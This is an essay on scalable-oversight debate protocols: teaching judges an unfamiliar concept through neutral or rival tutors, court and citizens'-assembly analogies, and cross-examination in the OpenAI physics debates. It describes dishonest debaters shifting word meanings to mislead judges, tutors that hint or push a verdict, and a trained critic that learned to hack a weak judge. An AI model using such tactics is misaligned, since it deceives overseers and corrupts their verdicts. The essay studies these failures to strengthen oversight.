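A more serious fault is that a tutor who can work out the answer may find it easier to hint at the answer than to teach the concept. During training, a good hint and a good lesson earn the same reward. A judge who has learned to follow hints is relying on a consultant with a good record, and has little protection if the tutor is mistaken about a new question or is pushing for a particular outcome. It therefore seems safer to train the tutor on the judge's test scores and to use verdict accuracy as an audit.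 If scores rise while verdicts get no better, the test is probably measuring the wrong thing.

### What the tutor should know

A tutor will find it harder to give hints if it doesn't know the answers. The designers could withhold the answers, or withhold the question too and just ask for a lesson on confounding. A tutor that hasn't been told about treatments A and B can't favour either, but it also won't know that this judge will have to tell a confounder from an effect of the treatment, so it might innocently teach the loose definition. Blinding an AI tutor is difficult anyway, because a model trained on a wide range of text will probably recognise the kidney-stone data from a mention of stone size.

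Whoever chooses the lesson's topic can also influence the verdict, even if the tutor is completely blind. A judge who gets a lesson on confounding just before a debate about a table will guess that confounding matters here, and may lean towards A before anyone has argued for it. This is why the tutor in the stages above explains both when to split a table and when to leave it whole. That lesson fits either verdict, and a blind tutor can tell from the request which distinction the judge will need.

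### A tutor built from the debaters' model

For a difficult question, the model behind the debaters may be the only one that understands the concept well enough to teach it. If that model has the loose definition of confounding, a tutor built from it will teach that definition, both debaters will rely on it, and nobody will object. If the model is biased towards one verdict, the tutor may well have the same bias.

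A study of AI judges by Carro and colleagues offers some indirect evidence on shared errors. The experimenters gave the judges true or false beliefs about a topic, showed them a debate, and then let them discuss it. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% after the discussion. In panels drawn from five different models, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. In three-member panels of a single model, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who alone held the wrong answer.

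These models were judging rather than teaching, and the experimenters had planted their errors. The mixed panels also used varied personas, so the difference may not come from the models alone. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a tutor as independent if it uses the same model as the debaters.

A tutor model from another developer helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the model being overseen, and models trained on much the same text may share many mistakes. For an established concept, a human expert can write the lesson and other experts can check it. Judges could use one lesson on confounding for thousands of verdicts, so the cost per verdict would be tiny.

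### Rival tutors

Designers who can't find a tutor without a side can appoint two with opposite sides.

1. Each tutor sees the question and both answers, and writes a lesson of the same length without seeing the other's.
2. The tutors exchange lessons. Each may write one objection to the other's lesson, and the other may reply.
3. The judge reads everything, with the lessons in random order, and takes a comprehension check that neither tutor wrote.
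4. The debate begins.

In the kidney-stone case, A's tutor would pick examples in which something that came before the treatment distorted the totals. B's tutor would pick examples in which splitting the table hid a treatment's benefit. Both lessons could be accurate, and together they would contain everything the judge needs. But to know which lesson applies, the judge would still have to notice that the two sets of examples differ in causal order. A's tutor has a reason to point this out, since stone size came before the treatment, and B's tutor has a reason to obscure it.

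One argument for using partisans is cost. *Partisan Advocates*, a theoretical paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, finds that a decision-maker can hire them for less than impartial agents, even when pay depends on the information they provide as well as on the decision. A tutor who wants to win already has a reason to look hard for a telling example, whereas the designers have to create that motive in a neutral tutor. The cost advantage may not hold for training AI tutors.

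Without a right of reply in the second stage, tutors might expect attacks that they can't answer and put less work into their lessons. Fluet and Lanzi find a similar effect in a model of a trial, though their model deals with hidden evidence and not with poor explanations. In the model, a party may present favourable evidence and hide unfavourable evidence. The opponent's questions can expose this, but they can also make an honest party look dishonest. If nobody can repair the damage, the court makes just as many errors on the same evidence as it would without questioning, but more of them go against the party under questioning. Parties then expect to win less often, so they put less effort into finding evidence, and decisions get worse overall. Follow-up questions from the party's own lawyer or the court reduce the errors on a given body of evidence, but they don't fully restore the parties'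 effort.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison that resembles a choice between rival tutors and debaters who teach. Weaker AI models judged 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong AI models disagreed and one of them was right. Choosing at random between the two answers would have scored 50%. Judges scored 49.2% on average after reading a five-round debate, and 57.0% after reading a separate five-turn case from each model. The separate cases did better in 8 of the 12 combinations of question set, model pair and judge.

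So a weak judge may get more from two uninterrupted accounts than from a debate between the models that wrote them. But both models were defending answers, not teaching a concept. The nearest result with people, from an experiment by Carro and colleagues, is less encouraging. In one arm, each judge read the debate and then discussed it with two AI models, one arguing for each statement. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

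### Mediation and agreed answers

Jiang and colleagues propose a protocol called disagreement resolution. They take the idea from human mediation, in which a third party helps two sides reach agreement instead of ruling between them. Two AI consultants begin with different answers. In each round, both read the other's argument, identify the crux (the premise or step that causes their disagreement) and decide whether to keep their answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds. The judge then reads the exchange and gives a verdict.

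In the kidney stone example, the consultants would probably soon find that they disagree about whether to split the table. They would then ask when doctors learned the stone size, and the consultant arguing for B would change sides.

Judges using this protocol averaged 62.1% and did better than with debate in 10 of the 12 combinations. Always following the stronger model of each pair would have scored 64.6%, but a judge would have to know which model was stronger. When the experimenters tried more capable judges with one of the pairs, the protocol no longer had an advantage over debate.

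The judge has very little effect on this result. The judge's accuracy is roughly T + Dq, where T is the share of questions on which the consultants end up agreeing on the right answer, D is the share on which they still disagree at the end, and q is the judge's chance of choosing correctly between them when they disagree. In the experiments D was at most 4%, so replacing a judge who guesses with a perfect one would add at most 2 percentage points. When the consultants agreed, one of the judge models accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases.

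The protocol therefore gets around a concept gap by leaving the judge almost nothing to decide. This works when the consultants are honest and competent, which Jiang and colleagues assume they generally are. It fails when both consultants settle on the same wrong answer, which the paper calls an agreement trap. With one pair of models on the hardest set of questions, accuracy was about 38%, worse than choosing at random between the two original answers. In the infection version of the kidney-stone case, two consultants who shared the loose definition would agree on A, and the judge would have no reason to doubt them.

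Mediation may be more useful for preparing the lesson than for reaching the verdict. The designers can use the crux to identify which concept the judge needs. The consultants could also agree on a definition, then return to arguing for opposite answers before a judge who has learned it. Nobody in these experiments tried this, and it would not remove an error that both consultants share.

### Which arrangement to use

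Debaters can teach a concept when it takes only a few sentences and an example that the judge can check. They may also have to teach one when the need for it becomes clear only during the debate. If judges keep failing paired cases after such debates, the explanations are too short or too partisan, and the concept needs a separate lesson.

A neutral tutor is the better choice for an established concept that comes up in many questions, such as confounding. Experts can write and check the lesson, and the designers can test it on judges and reuse it.

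Rival tutors make more sense when specialists disagree about what a concept means or where it applies, or when the designers suspect that any single tutor would favour one side. However, the judge then has to read two lessons instead of one. If both tutors come from the same model, they protect the judge against bias towards one side but not against a mistake they share.

For the kidney stone case, a mix of teachers looks best. An expert with no stake in the verdict writes one lesson on when to split a table. Before the judge sees it, each debater reads it and may add one worked example, to which the expert may reply. The judge then takes a comprehension check with equal numbers of tables that should and shouldn't be split, and the debate begins. If another concept comes up, the debaters explain it themselves, and the judge may ask the expert whether an explanation is sound but not which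 side is right. If there is no independent expert, the debaters can draft the lesson together, and rival tutors can teach whatever the debaters couldn't agree on.

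## How courts and citizens' assemblies teach lay judges

Courts often decide questions that depend on science the decision-maker never studied, and some schedule a lesson beforehand. Citizens' assemblies do the same for members of the public before they recommend a policy. Together, courts and assemblies have tried versions of all three arrangements of teachers, but they have rarely measured how much anyone learned.

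### Tutorials in patent cases

The technology tutorial in American patent cases is the closest thing in court to a lesson before a verdict. A patent's numbered claims define the invention it protects, and the two sides often disagree about what the words of a claim mean. The trial judge settles this at a hearing, and must read the words as a person with ordinary skill in that technology would have read them when the invention was made. According to *Early case management*, a guide from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, few trial judges have the necessary training. The parties therefore have to provide it.

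The *Standing Order for Patent Cases Before Judge Eumi K. Lee* (2024), from the federal trial court for the Northern District of California, sets out one version of the procedure.

1. The judge may schedule a tutorial one to two weeks before the hearing on the claims.
2. The two sides exchange their visual aids in advance.
3. Each side gets 30 to 45 minutes to explain the technology, and the patent holder normally goes first. Each chooses its own presenter, and the order recommends inventors and others who work directly with the technology.
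4. The judge may ask questions, but nobody may argue or cross-examine.
5. Neither side may rely later in the case on anything said at the tutorial.

If the sides agree to present together, they can ask for more time. In the Northern District of California's *Standing Order for Patent Cases Before District Judge Haywood S. Gilliam, Jr*, the judge also forbids argument and generally prefers a presenter who is not one of the lawyers. A third standing order from the Northern District of California encourages a joint tutorial but provides for separate ones if the sides can't agree.

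The fifth rule can affect how clearly and consistently a party teaches. In *Intellectual Ventures v. Symantec*, a 2015 case in Delaware, the patent holder's tutorial explained that its invention, a "post office" for email, was conceptually much like an ordinary post office. The judge quoted this explanation when he held the patent invalid. A party that expects its tutorial to be used against it has a reason to explain less clearly. But if the tutorial is off the record, a party can teach one meaning of a term and argue for another a week later. Designers of an oversight protocol must also choose between these risks. Inconsistency looks like the worse one for them, because an AI debater has no professional standing to lose by contradicting itself.

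Tutorials are popular with the judges who use them. In *Patent Claim Construction*, Eyre, Cecil and Topor (2008) surveyed federal trial judges who had recently handled patent cases. Of the 26 who said how they had educated themselves, 17 had used an overview or tutorial prepared by the parties, five a written background report and two a technical adviser. When asked about the whole process of interpreting the claims, 31 of 34 judges said they would have changed nothing. Their satisfaction is weak evidence that they understood the technology. Eyre and colleagues also quote an earlier count of appeals, in which the appeals court rejected the trial judge's reading of 34.5% of the terms it reviewed. Neither set of figures includes a comparison between judges who had a tutorial and judges who did not.

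In a pair of separate tutorials, rival tutors each teach the judge but are not allowed to argue. This ban is hard to enforce because presenters can help their side through their choice of what to teach. In the kidney-stone case, A's presenter could spend the full 45 minutes on tables that ought to be split, without making any argument.

Another difficulty in court is that one side may be able to spend more on teaching the judge. The defendants in the *Symantec* litigation spent $131,043.60, excluding lawyers' fees, on a tutorial and slides for the hearing, which a poorer opponent could not have matched. An AI protocol should be fairer in this respect, because two copies of one model start with equal skill and can have equal budgets.

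Some courts outside the United States ask the parties for something closer to a shared lesson. WIPO's *An International Guide to Patent Case Management for Judges* describes technical primers that both parties accept, and statements of which parts of a field's common knowledge they agree on and which they dispute. Debaters drafting a lesson together could use the same two documents to separate the material they both accept from the disputed material that rival tutors must teach.

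### Technical advisers and court-appointed experts

A trial judge who doesn't want to learn from the parties can bring in a specialist, in one of two roles.

| | Technical adviser | Court-appointed expert |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Explains jargon, theory and the parties' evidence to the judge | Investigates a disputed issue and reports findings |
| May add evidence | No | Yes |
| Parties may question | Generally no | Yes, before the trial and during it |
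| Nearest arrangement | Neutral tutor | Neutral tutor who may also recommend a verdict |

According to WIPO, the adviser should act as "a sounding board or tutor". The federal appeals court for patents approved the use of advisers in *TechSearch v. Intel* (2002), but insisted on safeguards to stop them from introducing new evidence or influencing how the judge resolves disputed facts. Those safeguards are hard to check because much of the teaching happens in private.

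Federal Rule of Evidence 706 governs the second role. According to CounselStack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the court may invite nominations, and may appoint an expert the parties agree on or one of its own choosing. In most civil cases the parties pay, in shares that the court decides, and the court may tell the jury who appointed the expert (*Rule 706*). In Judge Gilliam's version, the parties try to agree on three names, he picks one, and they split the cost equally, which is a good way to find someone neutral.

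Courts seldom appoint their own experts. Of the 431 federal trial judges who responded to the survey in *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993), only 86 had ever appointed one under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, and just over half of those had done so only once. Yet 87% of those who answered the question thought such experts would help in at least some cases. Judges saw appointing an expert as a last resort for cases where the two sides had failed to inform them. They also tended to notice the need too late, and had trouble getting the expert paid.

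When courts did appoint an expert, the expert's view nearly always prevailed. Cecil and Willging asked whether the disputed issue was resolved in line with the expert's advice. Of 58 answers, 51 were yes and two were no. The other five described experts who gave no advice or whose information was one of several factors. In one case, a court-appointed doctor examined many workers who were claiming damages, and the jury followed the doctor's finding on every worker, including those the finding went against.

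These figures don't prove that judges deferred blindly. Judges appointed experts mainly when the parties' own evidence was missing or deadlocked, so any competent expert would have swayed the outcome. In 21 of the 51 cases, the judge volunteered that the expert's opinion was not the only factor, or not the most important one. Psychologists running mock trials had also found no evidence that jurors gave an expert extra weight because the court had appointed them. Verdicts would also tend to agree with the experts if the experts were usually right, which the survey could not establish.

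Still, the pattern is a good reason not to let a neutral tutor weigh in on the verdict. In the patent and trade-secret cases, judges typically wanted the expert to teach them by interpreting technical information. In many of the injury cases, they wanted the expert to settle a dispute between the parties' doctors. An AI tutor that moves from teaching to settling disputes becomes a consultant with no opponent to challenge it.

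Three of the judges made a habit of asking the expert for a preliminary report and allowing revisions only after the expert had read the reports from the parties' experts. Designers could likewise keep a neutral tutor's first draft and compare it with the final lesson to see what the debaters' objections changed.

It is unclear whether people would defer to an AI tutor as they defer to an eminent doctor. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on the scores that some criminal courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Judges often override these scores, which have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. But a score is only a prediction, and most of the tools are simple statistical formulas. People may trust a fluent tutor that answers questions far more, whether or not it deserves that trust.

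Neutral teaching also needs someone to vet it, and people can dispute the vetting. American judges have a *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the National Academy of Sciences produces with the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research office. The latest edition was the first to include a chapter on climate science. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026) reports that more than two dozen state attorneys general demanded the chapter's withdrawal on January 29, 2026, and that the center had removed it by February 6. The Academy later also took the chapter down, pending an independent review of how it was developed. Scientific American's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges’ manual* (2026) reports the reply from the chapter's authors that scientists and judges had reviewed it to the same standard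 as every other chapter.

So expert review may not be enough to make a lesson acceptable to the side that expects it to hurt their case. A lesson on confounding is unlikely to draw such objections, but lessons for questions about public policy might. Designers would do well to decide who hears objections, and what counts as a valid one, before they know which side will object.

### What opposing experts teach jurors

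In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of court. If a judge let some through, the Court expected cross-examination and contrary evidence to protect the jury. This assumes that the opposing sides will teach jurors whatever they need to know during the trial. The psychologist Margaret Kovera has spent much of the past three decades testing that assumption, and reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

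Kovera and a colleague asked judges to read about a psychologist's planned testimony in a sexual harassment case. Some judges read that the testimony rested on a sound study, while others read about a study with no control group or with a confounder. The flaws did not affect whether judges would admit the testimony. Lawyers did no better with the same materials. 95% said they would ask the court to exclude the testimony, whatever the study's quality, and they criticised the sound study's design as often as the flawed ones. In other experiments, jurors missed the same problems.

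Levett and Kovera (2008) then tested whether an opposing expert would help. Adults from the community read the transcript of a child sexual abuse trial in which a defence expert testified about how suggestible child witnesses are. The experimenters varied the quality of the research behind this testimony and the reply to it. Some jurors read no opposing testimony, some read standard opposing testimony from a prosecution expert, and some read testimony from a prosecution expert who addressed the methods of the defence expert's research.

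The design distinguishes between an opposing expert teaching jurors to recognise flawed research and only making them suspicious. Suppose that without the opposing expert's reply, 60% of jurors believe the defence expert, whether the research is sound or flawed. Teaching should lower that share only when the research is flawed, while suspicion should lower it in both cases.

When an opposing expert appeared, jurors grew sceptical of both experts. They also returned more guilty verdicts, regardless of whether the defence expert's research was valid or the reply discussed methods. Jurors who read the reply about methods rated the valid study higher than the one without a control group, a faint sign of learning, but the difference was only marginally significant and did not appear in their verdicts.

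A mock trial with 155 participants seems to show the opposite, but it could not distinguish jurors who understood why the testimony was invalid from jurors who had merely become suspicious of experts. The prosecution relied on invalid testimony about a hair comparison. Jurors gave more not guilty verdicts when a defence expert explained its limits, while the judge's instructions had no effect. Because the hair testimony was invalid in every version of the trial, both kinds of juror would have voted the same way.

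Two other results are more encouraging. Austin and Kovera (2015) found that a scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors notice a missing control group, although similar questioning in other experiments did not help jurors notice a poor measure or an unreliable psychological test. Jones and Kovera (2015) found that an opposing expert made jurors more discerning when the criticism came with a visual demonstration of how each flaw undermined the conclusion. The Association for Psychological Science article does not give the size of either effect. Both results fit the idea that a judge needs to see why an objection matters, not just hear an expert raise it.

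The jurors are most like a judge who is taught by debaters as they argue, or by rival tutors. The comparison is imperfect. In a criminal trial, doubt about the defence's expert helps the prosecution, but a judge who distrusts both debaters still has to choose an answer and will be close to guessing. Mock jurors who read a transcript also can't ask questions or take a comprehension check. AI debaters are likely to know what a confounder is, whereas many of the lawyers apparently did not know which flaws to attack.

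### Experts who answer together

In an ordinary trial, one side's expert may testify days after the other's, and the judge has to work out where they actually disagree. Australian courts developed an alternative called concurrent evidence, which lawyers nicknamed "hot-tubbing", and English courts allow it too. It usually goes like this.

1. The experts meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why.
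2. At the trial they take the oath and sit together.
3. The judge takes them through the disputed points one at a time. Each expert answers, comments on the other's answer and may put questions to the other.
4. The lawyers then ask questions of their own.

In the kidney stone example, the joint statement would probably record only one dispute, over whether to split the table. The judge could then ask each expert what would change if the rows recorded infection instead of stone size. Neither expert could easily evade the question in front of the other.

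In concurrent evidence, opposing experts teach the judge and must answer each other on the spot. The method's first step resembles the search for a crux in Jiang and colleagues' mediation protocol. Support for the method comes largely from judges and lawyers who have used it. Courts rarely find out the right answer afterwards, so it is hard to say whether concurrent evidence makes decisions more accurate.

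The method also relies on pressures that don't apply to an AI tutor. The experts are under oath, their duty to the court comes before their duty to the client, and a colleague who knows the field is listening. A foolish claim can hurt their reputation for the rest of their careers. Designers would have to build a substitute into the tutors' rewards, for instance a penalty for any statement that a later audit finds false. But unlike courts, they can test the same tutor on thousands of questions with known answers before they trust it.

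### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

A citizens' assembly brings together a roughly representative group of people, chosen partly by lottery, to study an issue and recommend what to do about it. In 2004 the government of British Columbia asked 160 citizens whether the province should change its voting system. For the first months of the year, political scientists on the assembly's staff taught them how different systems turn votes into seats. After public hearings and deliberation, the members voted by a large majority to recommend a change. They had to learn new concepts before they could compare the options, so the assembly is a closer parallel to teaching a judge during oversight than most trials are.

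A deliberative poll, a format devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, is much shorter. Organisers survey a random sample of people and send them a briefing that gives the arguments for and against several policies. An advisory group that includes people from competing sides normally reviews the briefing for accuracy and balance. The participants then meet, often for a weekend, to discuss the issue in moderated small groups and to question panels of experts and politicians who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the survey again.

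This combines a neutral tutor with rival ones. Participants get a single briefing that the rivals have vetted, and in the panels they hear the remaining disagreements from people who hold the opposing views. This mix of teachers is close to the one suggested for the kidney-stone case.

Participants in deliberative polls generally answer more questions correctly at the end than at the start, so they do learn something. But most of the questions test facts, and a person can learn the size of a budget without learning a new concept. The scores also can't show whether participants learned from the briefing, the panels, the discussions or their own reading.

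Critics object that organisers can shape the outcome through the question they ask, even if the teaching is balanced. British Columbia's government limited its assembly to considering how votes are converted into seats, so members could not propose a larger legislature. In 2020 six committees of the House of Commons asked Climate Assembly UK how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050. The 2050 target was already law. Extinction Rebellion, a protest group that wanted a 2025 target, complained that members could not choose an earlier date.

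Oversight protocols are open to the same objection. A debate over whether treatment A or treatment B works better for kidney stones leaves out shock wave treatment, which succeeded more often than either. A lesson on confounding would not reveal this omission to the judge, and neither debater has a reason to mention it.

Members of a citizens' assembly weigh values as well as facts, so there is often no correct answer to score them against, whereas the designers of an oversight protocol can test an AI tutor on questions that do have one. An assembly can also spend months on one issue, which would be impractical for every verdict used to train an AI system.

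## Fixing what a new term means

A judge who has just learned a technical term is unlikely to notice when a debater starts using it in a different sense. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019, when they staged debates between people over physics questions that confused the judges. Their notes are probably still the most detailed account of what goes wrong when someone has to learn a concept from two competing debaters.

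### The OpenAI physics debates

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a search for rules that would let non-experts get correct answers from experts. If the rules worked with people who knew physics, they might also work for training an AI system that knows more than its judges. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and another argued for a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most 10 minutes on the debate.

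The team tried hiding a text from the judge, but settled on problems from *Thinking Physics*, partly because they use concepts the judge finds unfamiliar and confusing. The book's questions are short and tricky, and need careful understanding but little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same. The debaters also had to understand why their answer was right. A question about slinkies caused trouble because nobody on the team could easily find a convincing explanation, although videos showed what happens.

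In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and the judges were workers hired online, who tended to rush. The team then brought in better judges who could question the debaters, but the debates were still unreliable, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or answer with another question, and the judge lost track of which objections still stood.

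To prevent this, the team divided debates into rounds. In each round, the debaters make a few claims and object to each other's, and the next round deals with a single disputed objection. The judge decides the whole debate on the narrow claim left in the final round. This made evasion harder but exposed a problem with the words the debaters used.

In *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up, Barnes and Christiano report that the team had also begun screening its judges. It accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This is a sensible way to recruit for any test of a lesson because it selects people who reason well but probably lack the concepts.

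### The iceberg's displacement

One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water. Suppose the ice in the iceberg weighs 1,000 grams. The air in the bubble weighs almost nothing, so the iceberg displaces 1,000 cubic centimetres of water with or without it. Before the air escapes, the space below the waterline might contain 800 cubic centimetres of ice and 200 of air. Afterwards, water fills the bubble's space and the ice settles lower, leaving 1,000 cubic centimetres of ice below the waterline. "The iceberg's displacement" could refer to the volume of both ice and air below the waterline or only to the volume of ice there.

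| | Ice and air | Ice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Volume below the waterline before | 1,000 cm³ | 800 cm³ |
| Volume below the waterline after | 1,000 cm³ | 1,000 cm³ |
| "The displacement increases" | False | True |
| "If the displacement increases, the water spills over" | True | False |

The argument needs both statements to be true, and neither meaning makes them both true. But if the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the dishonest one can claim to have meant the ice alone. If the honest debater instead denies that the water would spill over, the dishonest one can switch to meaning the ice and air together. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

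A debater can use the same trick with the word "confounder". In the infection version of the kidney-stone case, A's debater argues that infection is a confounder and that a fair comparison splits the table by confounders. The first claim is true only under the loose definition, and the second only under a stricter one, in which a confounder must influence which treatment the patient gets. A judge who has just learned the word may accept both claims.

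### Too few words to be exact

Under the team's later rules, a debater had 250 characters for a main claim and two to four supporting claims. With four supporting claims, that is an average of 50 characters per claim. "The iceberg's displacement" takes 26 characters, but the exact phrase "The volume of ice below the waterline, not counting the air bubble" takes 66, which is more than one claim's share.

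The judge can't rule against whoever is vague, because the honest debater is working within the same limit and will be vague too. Breaking the argument into small pieces also removes the context that would show which meaning a debater intended. An honest debater can try to explain that the opponent changed a term's meaning between the first and third rounds, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably. They expected the problem to be much worse with harder concepts, since volume and displacement are fairly easy for a judge to grasp.

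Longer messages would help with icebergs, but some things are too big to describe exactly in any message the judge could read. The team's formal example is a computer that runs for 2ⁿ steps. Its state (everything in its memory at one moment) is longer than the entire debate. A dishonest debater gives the wrong final state.

If states were short, the honest debater could catch the lie by repeatedly halving the computation. The dishonest debater has to give the state at the midpoint, and because the final state is wrong, at least one half must contain an error. The honest debater challenges a half that does, the dishonest debater gives the state at its midpoint, and so on. Twenty halvings reduce about a million steps to one, which the judge can check.

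When states are too long to write out, the dishonest debater can only describe the midpoint, and a vast number of states may fit the description. After a couple of rounds, many of these states could follow from the start of the disputed stretch and many others could lead to its end, but none does both. The dishonest debater can wait until the honest debater challenges one half and then choose a state that makes that half correct, so no manageable number of ordinary questions will show which half contains the error.

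### True claims in a misleading framework

The team also noticed a problem that exact language would not have solved. The dishonest debater often broke the question down in the wrong way, then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. The outcome tended to be worse when the honest debater spent the debate attacking this breakdown than when they built an argument of their own.

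In the original kidney-stone case, B's debater can do this by opening with the totals. If A's debater starts by looking for a mistake in those figures, they will find none, and the judge will already have begun to treat the totals as what matters.

The team responded by making the rounds symmetrical. Both debaters present their own arguments at the same time, and then each attacks the other's. Barnes and Christiano describe another fix, which is to ask in each round which answer is better given the claims made so far. An opponent who accepts every claim can then dispute whether the claims support the conclusion. For example, A's debater could concede both totals and argue that they don't show which treatment works better.

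A lesson needs the same protection, because it gives the judge a framework before the debate starts. A biased choice of examples can slant that framework even if every statement in the lesson is true. Both sides should therefore explain how they would break down the question before anyone writes the definitions.

### Cross-examination

According to a podcast interview (Filan, 2021), Beth Barnes, one of the researchers, at first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need. This was unworkable because an opponent can take an argument in too many directions. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism, suggested questioning an earlier version of the debater instead. A statement then means whatever the debater would have said it meant immediately after writing it.

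The team called this cross-examination. Unlike a witness in court, who usually has some idea where a question is leading, the copy of the debater has not seen the later debate.

1. The dishonest debater claims that the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The system saves a copy of the debater at that moment.
2. The honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the ice and the air or only the ice. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters long.
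3. The copy answers without knowing which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning.
4. If the answer is "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the inference, because more ice below the waterline doesn't mean that more water is displaced in total. If the answer is "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that all of this sinks lower, since the air escapes.
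5. If the copy refuses to choose, the honest debater rephrases the question. If it keeps evading, the honest debater shows the judge the exchange.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes.

A dishonest debater could also answer at random. Asking the same question several times would then produce a contradiction to show the judge. The rules allow about ten attempts and let the questioner choose which answer to quote, which seems too generous to the questioner. If an honest debater's copies misspeak 5% of the time, ten answers have a 40% chance of including at least one mistake. Showing the judge how many copies gave each answer would be fairer.

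The method is easy to use with language models. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) suggest running another copy of the model, or removing the debate's earlier messages from what the model sees. Training with it may be harder, because a dishonest debater does best by agreeing with its own copies while being unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues suspected that this game has no stable solution, which could make training erratic.

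### What the theory promises

Cross-examination also solves the problem of the enormous computer. The honest debater questions copies of its opponent saved at the start of the debate, asking each for a single bit of one state of the computation. The copies don't know which half of the computation is in dispute. If they answer consistently, their answers define one complete history of the computation, although nobody writes it out. The honest debater finds the step where that history goes wrong, and the judge checks the few bits involved.

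Irving and colleagues' theorem about ordinary debate covers the class PSPACE. Cross-examination extends the result to NEXP, which contains PSPACE. Roughly, a question belongs to NEXP if a "yes" answer always has a proof that a computer could check step by step, even if the proof is exponentially long. So in theory, a judge who can check only a few small steps can be confident in an answer whose full proof is too long for anyone to read.

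This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can find a single error anywhere in an exponentially long argument. Barnes and Christiano later called their hopes for real debaters overly optimistic. They argue that with limited debaters, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters can verify. The class of questions then shrinks to MA, which is roughly the questions whose answers have a proof of manageable length. Cross-examination doesn't solve the separate problem of arguments too large for any debater to check. The argument for cross-examination also assumes that each debater can predict the other's answers, which is plausible when both are copies of one model.

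Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a more modest theorem for an honest debater with realistic limits. One debater writes out all the reasoning, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that part. The theorem applies when people could have confirmed every step through careful study.

All of these results depend on the judge assessing the last small step correctly, which a judge with a concept gap may be unable to do. Cross-examination can force a debater to admit to meaning "only the ice", but the judge still has to understand that the water level depends on the total volume below the waterline. Cross-examination stops a debater from changing what a term means, but it can't replace the lesson because it doesn't teach the judge the concept.

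### Evidence since 2019

Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but their evidence is a few worked examples rather than a comparison of verdicts. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* asks whether human experiments can replicate the benefit, and notes that more recent experiments, such as the one by Michael and colleagues, left out cross-examination. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication.

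Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the OpenAI team devised two substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer about an opponent's earlier statement may return the debate to the point where the opponent made that statement. The opponent confirms the meaning, and they replay the debate from there. This depends on good faith, since a debater who is losing could keep sending the debate back. In the other, each debater has a teammate who has read the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers in the debater's place. This gives debaters a reason to leave their teammates clear notes about what they mean.

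Carro and colleagues used a simpler safeguard in their 2026 experiment, which had no cross-examination. They required each debater to keep its reasoning consistent with one general position on the topic. They worried that AI models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards the same view and express it in different words. The rule probably keeps the debaters' positions distinct, but a debater can still use one word in two senses while defending a single position.

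Exposing a contradiction may not be enough to make a judge penalise it. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) describes a training experiment in which one AI model proposed answers to competition mathematics problems, another criticised them, and a weaker model judged. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree that an answer appeared correct and then denounce it forcefully in the last turn. The judge could read both messages, yet it increasingly rejected correct answers. The judge was a small AI model, and a person might well have noticed the reversal. The proposer also couldn't point it out, because the critic had the last word. Even so, it seems safer for the rules to penalise a contradiction automatically than to rely on the judge to do so.

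### A shared glossary

Cross-examination settles what a term means after a dispute has begun. The designers can instead define the few terms a verdict depends on beforehand, much as judges interpret the words of a patent claim before trial. Barnes gave up on listing every claim in advance because there were too many, but listing three or four terms is feasible.

In both the iceberg and confounder arguments, the debater applies a term in one sense, then draws a conclusion that depends on another. So a glossary entry should state both when the term applies and what follows when it does. The two sides could agree on the entries as follows.

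1. Both debaters state at the same time how they would break down the question and which unfamiliar terms they need. If they are unsure which terms matter, they can look for the crux of their disagreement, as the AI consultants do in the protocol by Jiang and colleagues.
2. The neutral tutor who is writing the lesson proposes an entry for each term. If there is no neutral tutor, the debater who wants to use the term proposes one, and the opponent may offer an alternative.
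3. Each debater may test another party's entry with up to five borderline cases. For each case, ten fresh copies of an AI proposer see only the entry and the case. They state whether the term applies and whether the conclusion follows. If the proposer is a person, colleagues who haven't seen the debate can answer instead.
4. If the answers differ, the entry is too vague and the proposer rewrites it. The proposer also rewrites it if the answers agree that the term applies but a debater can show that the conclusion is false.
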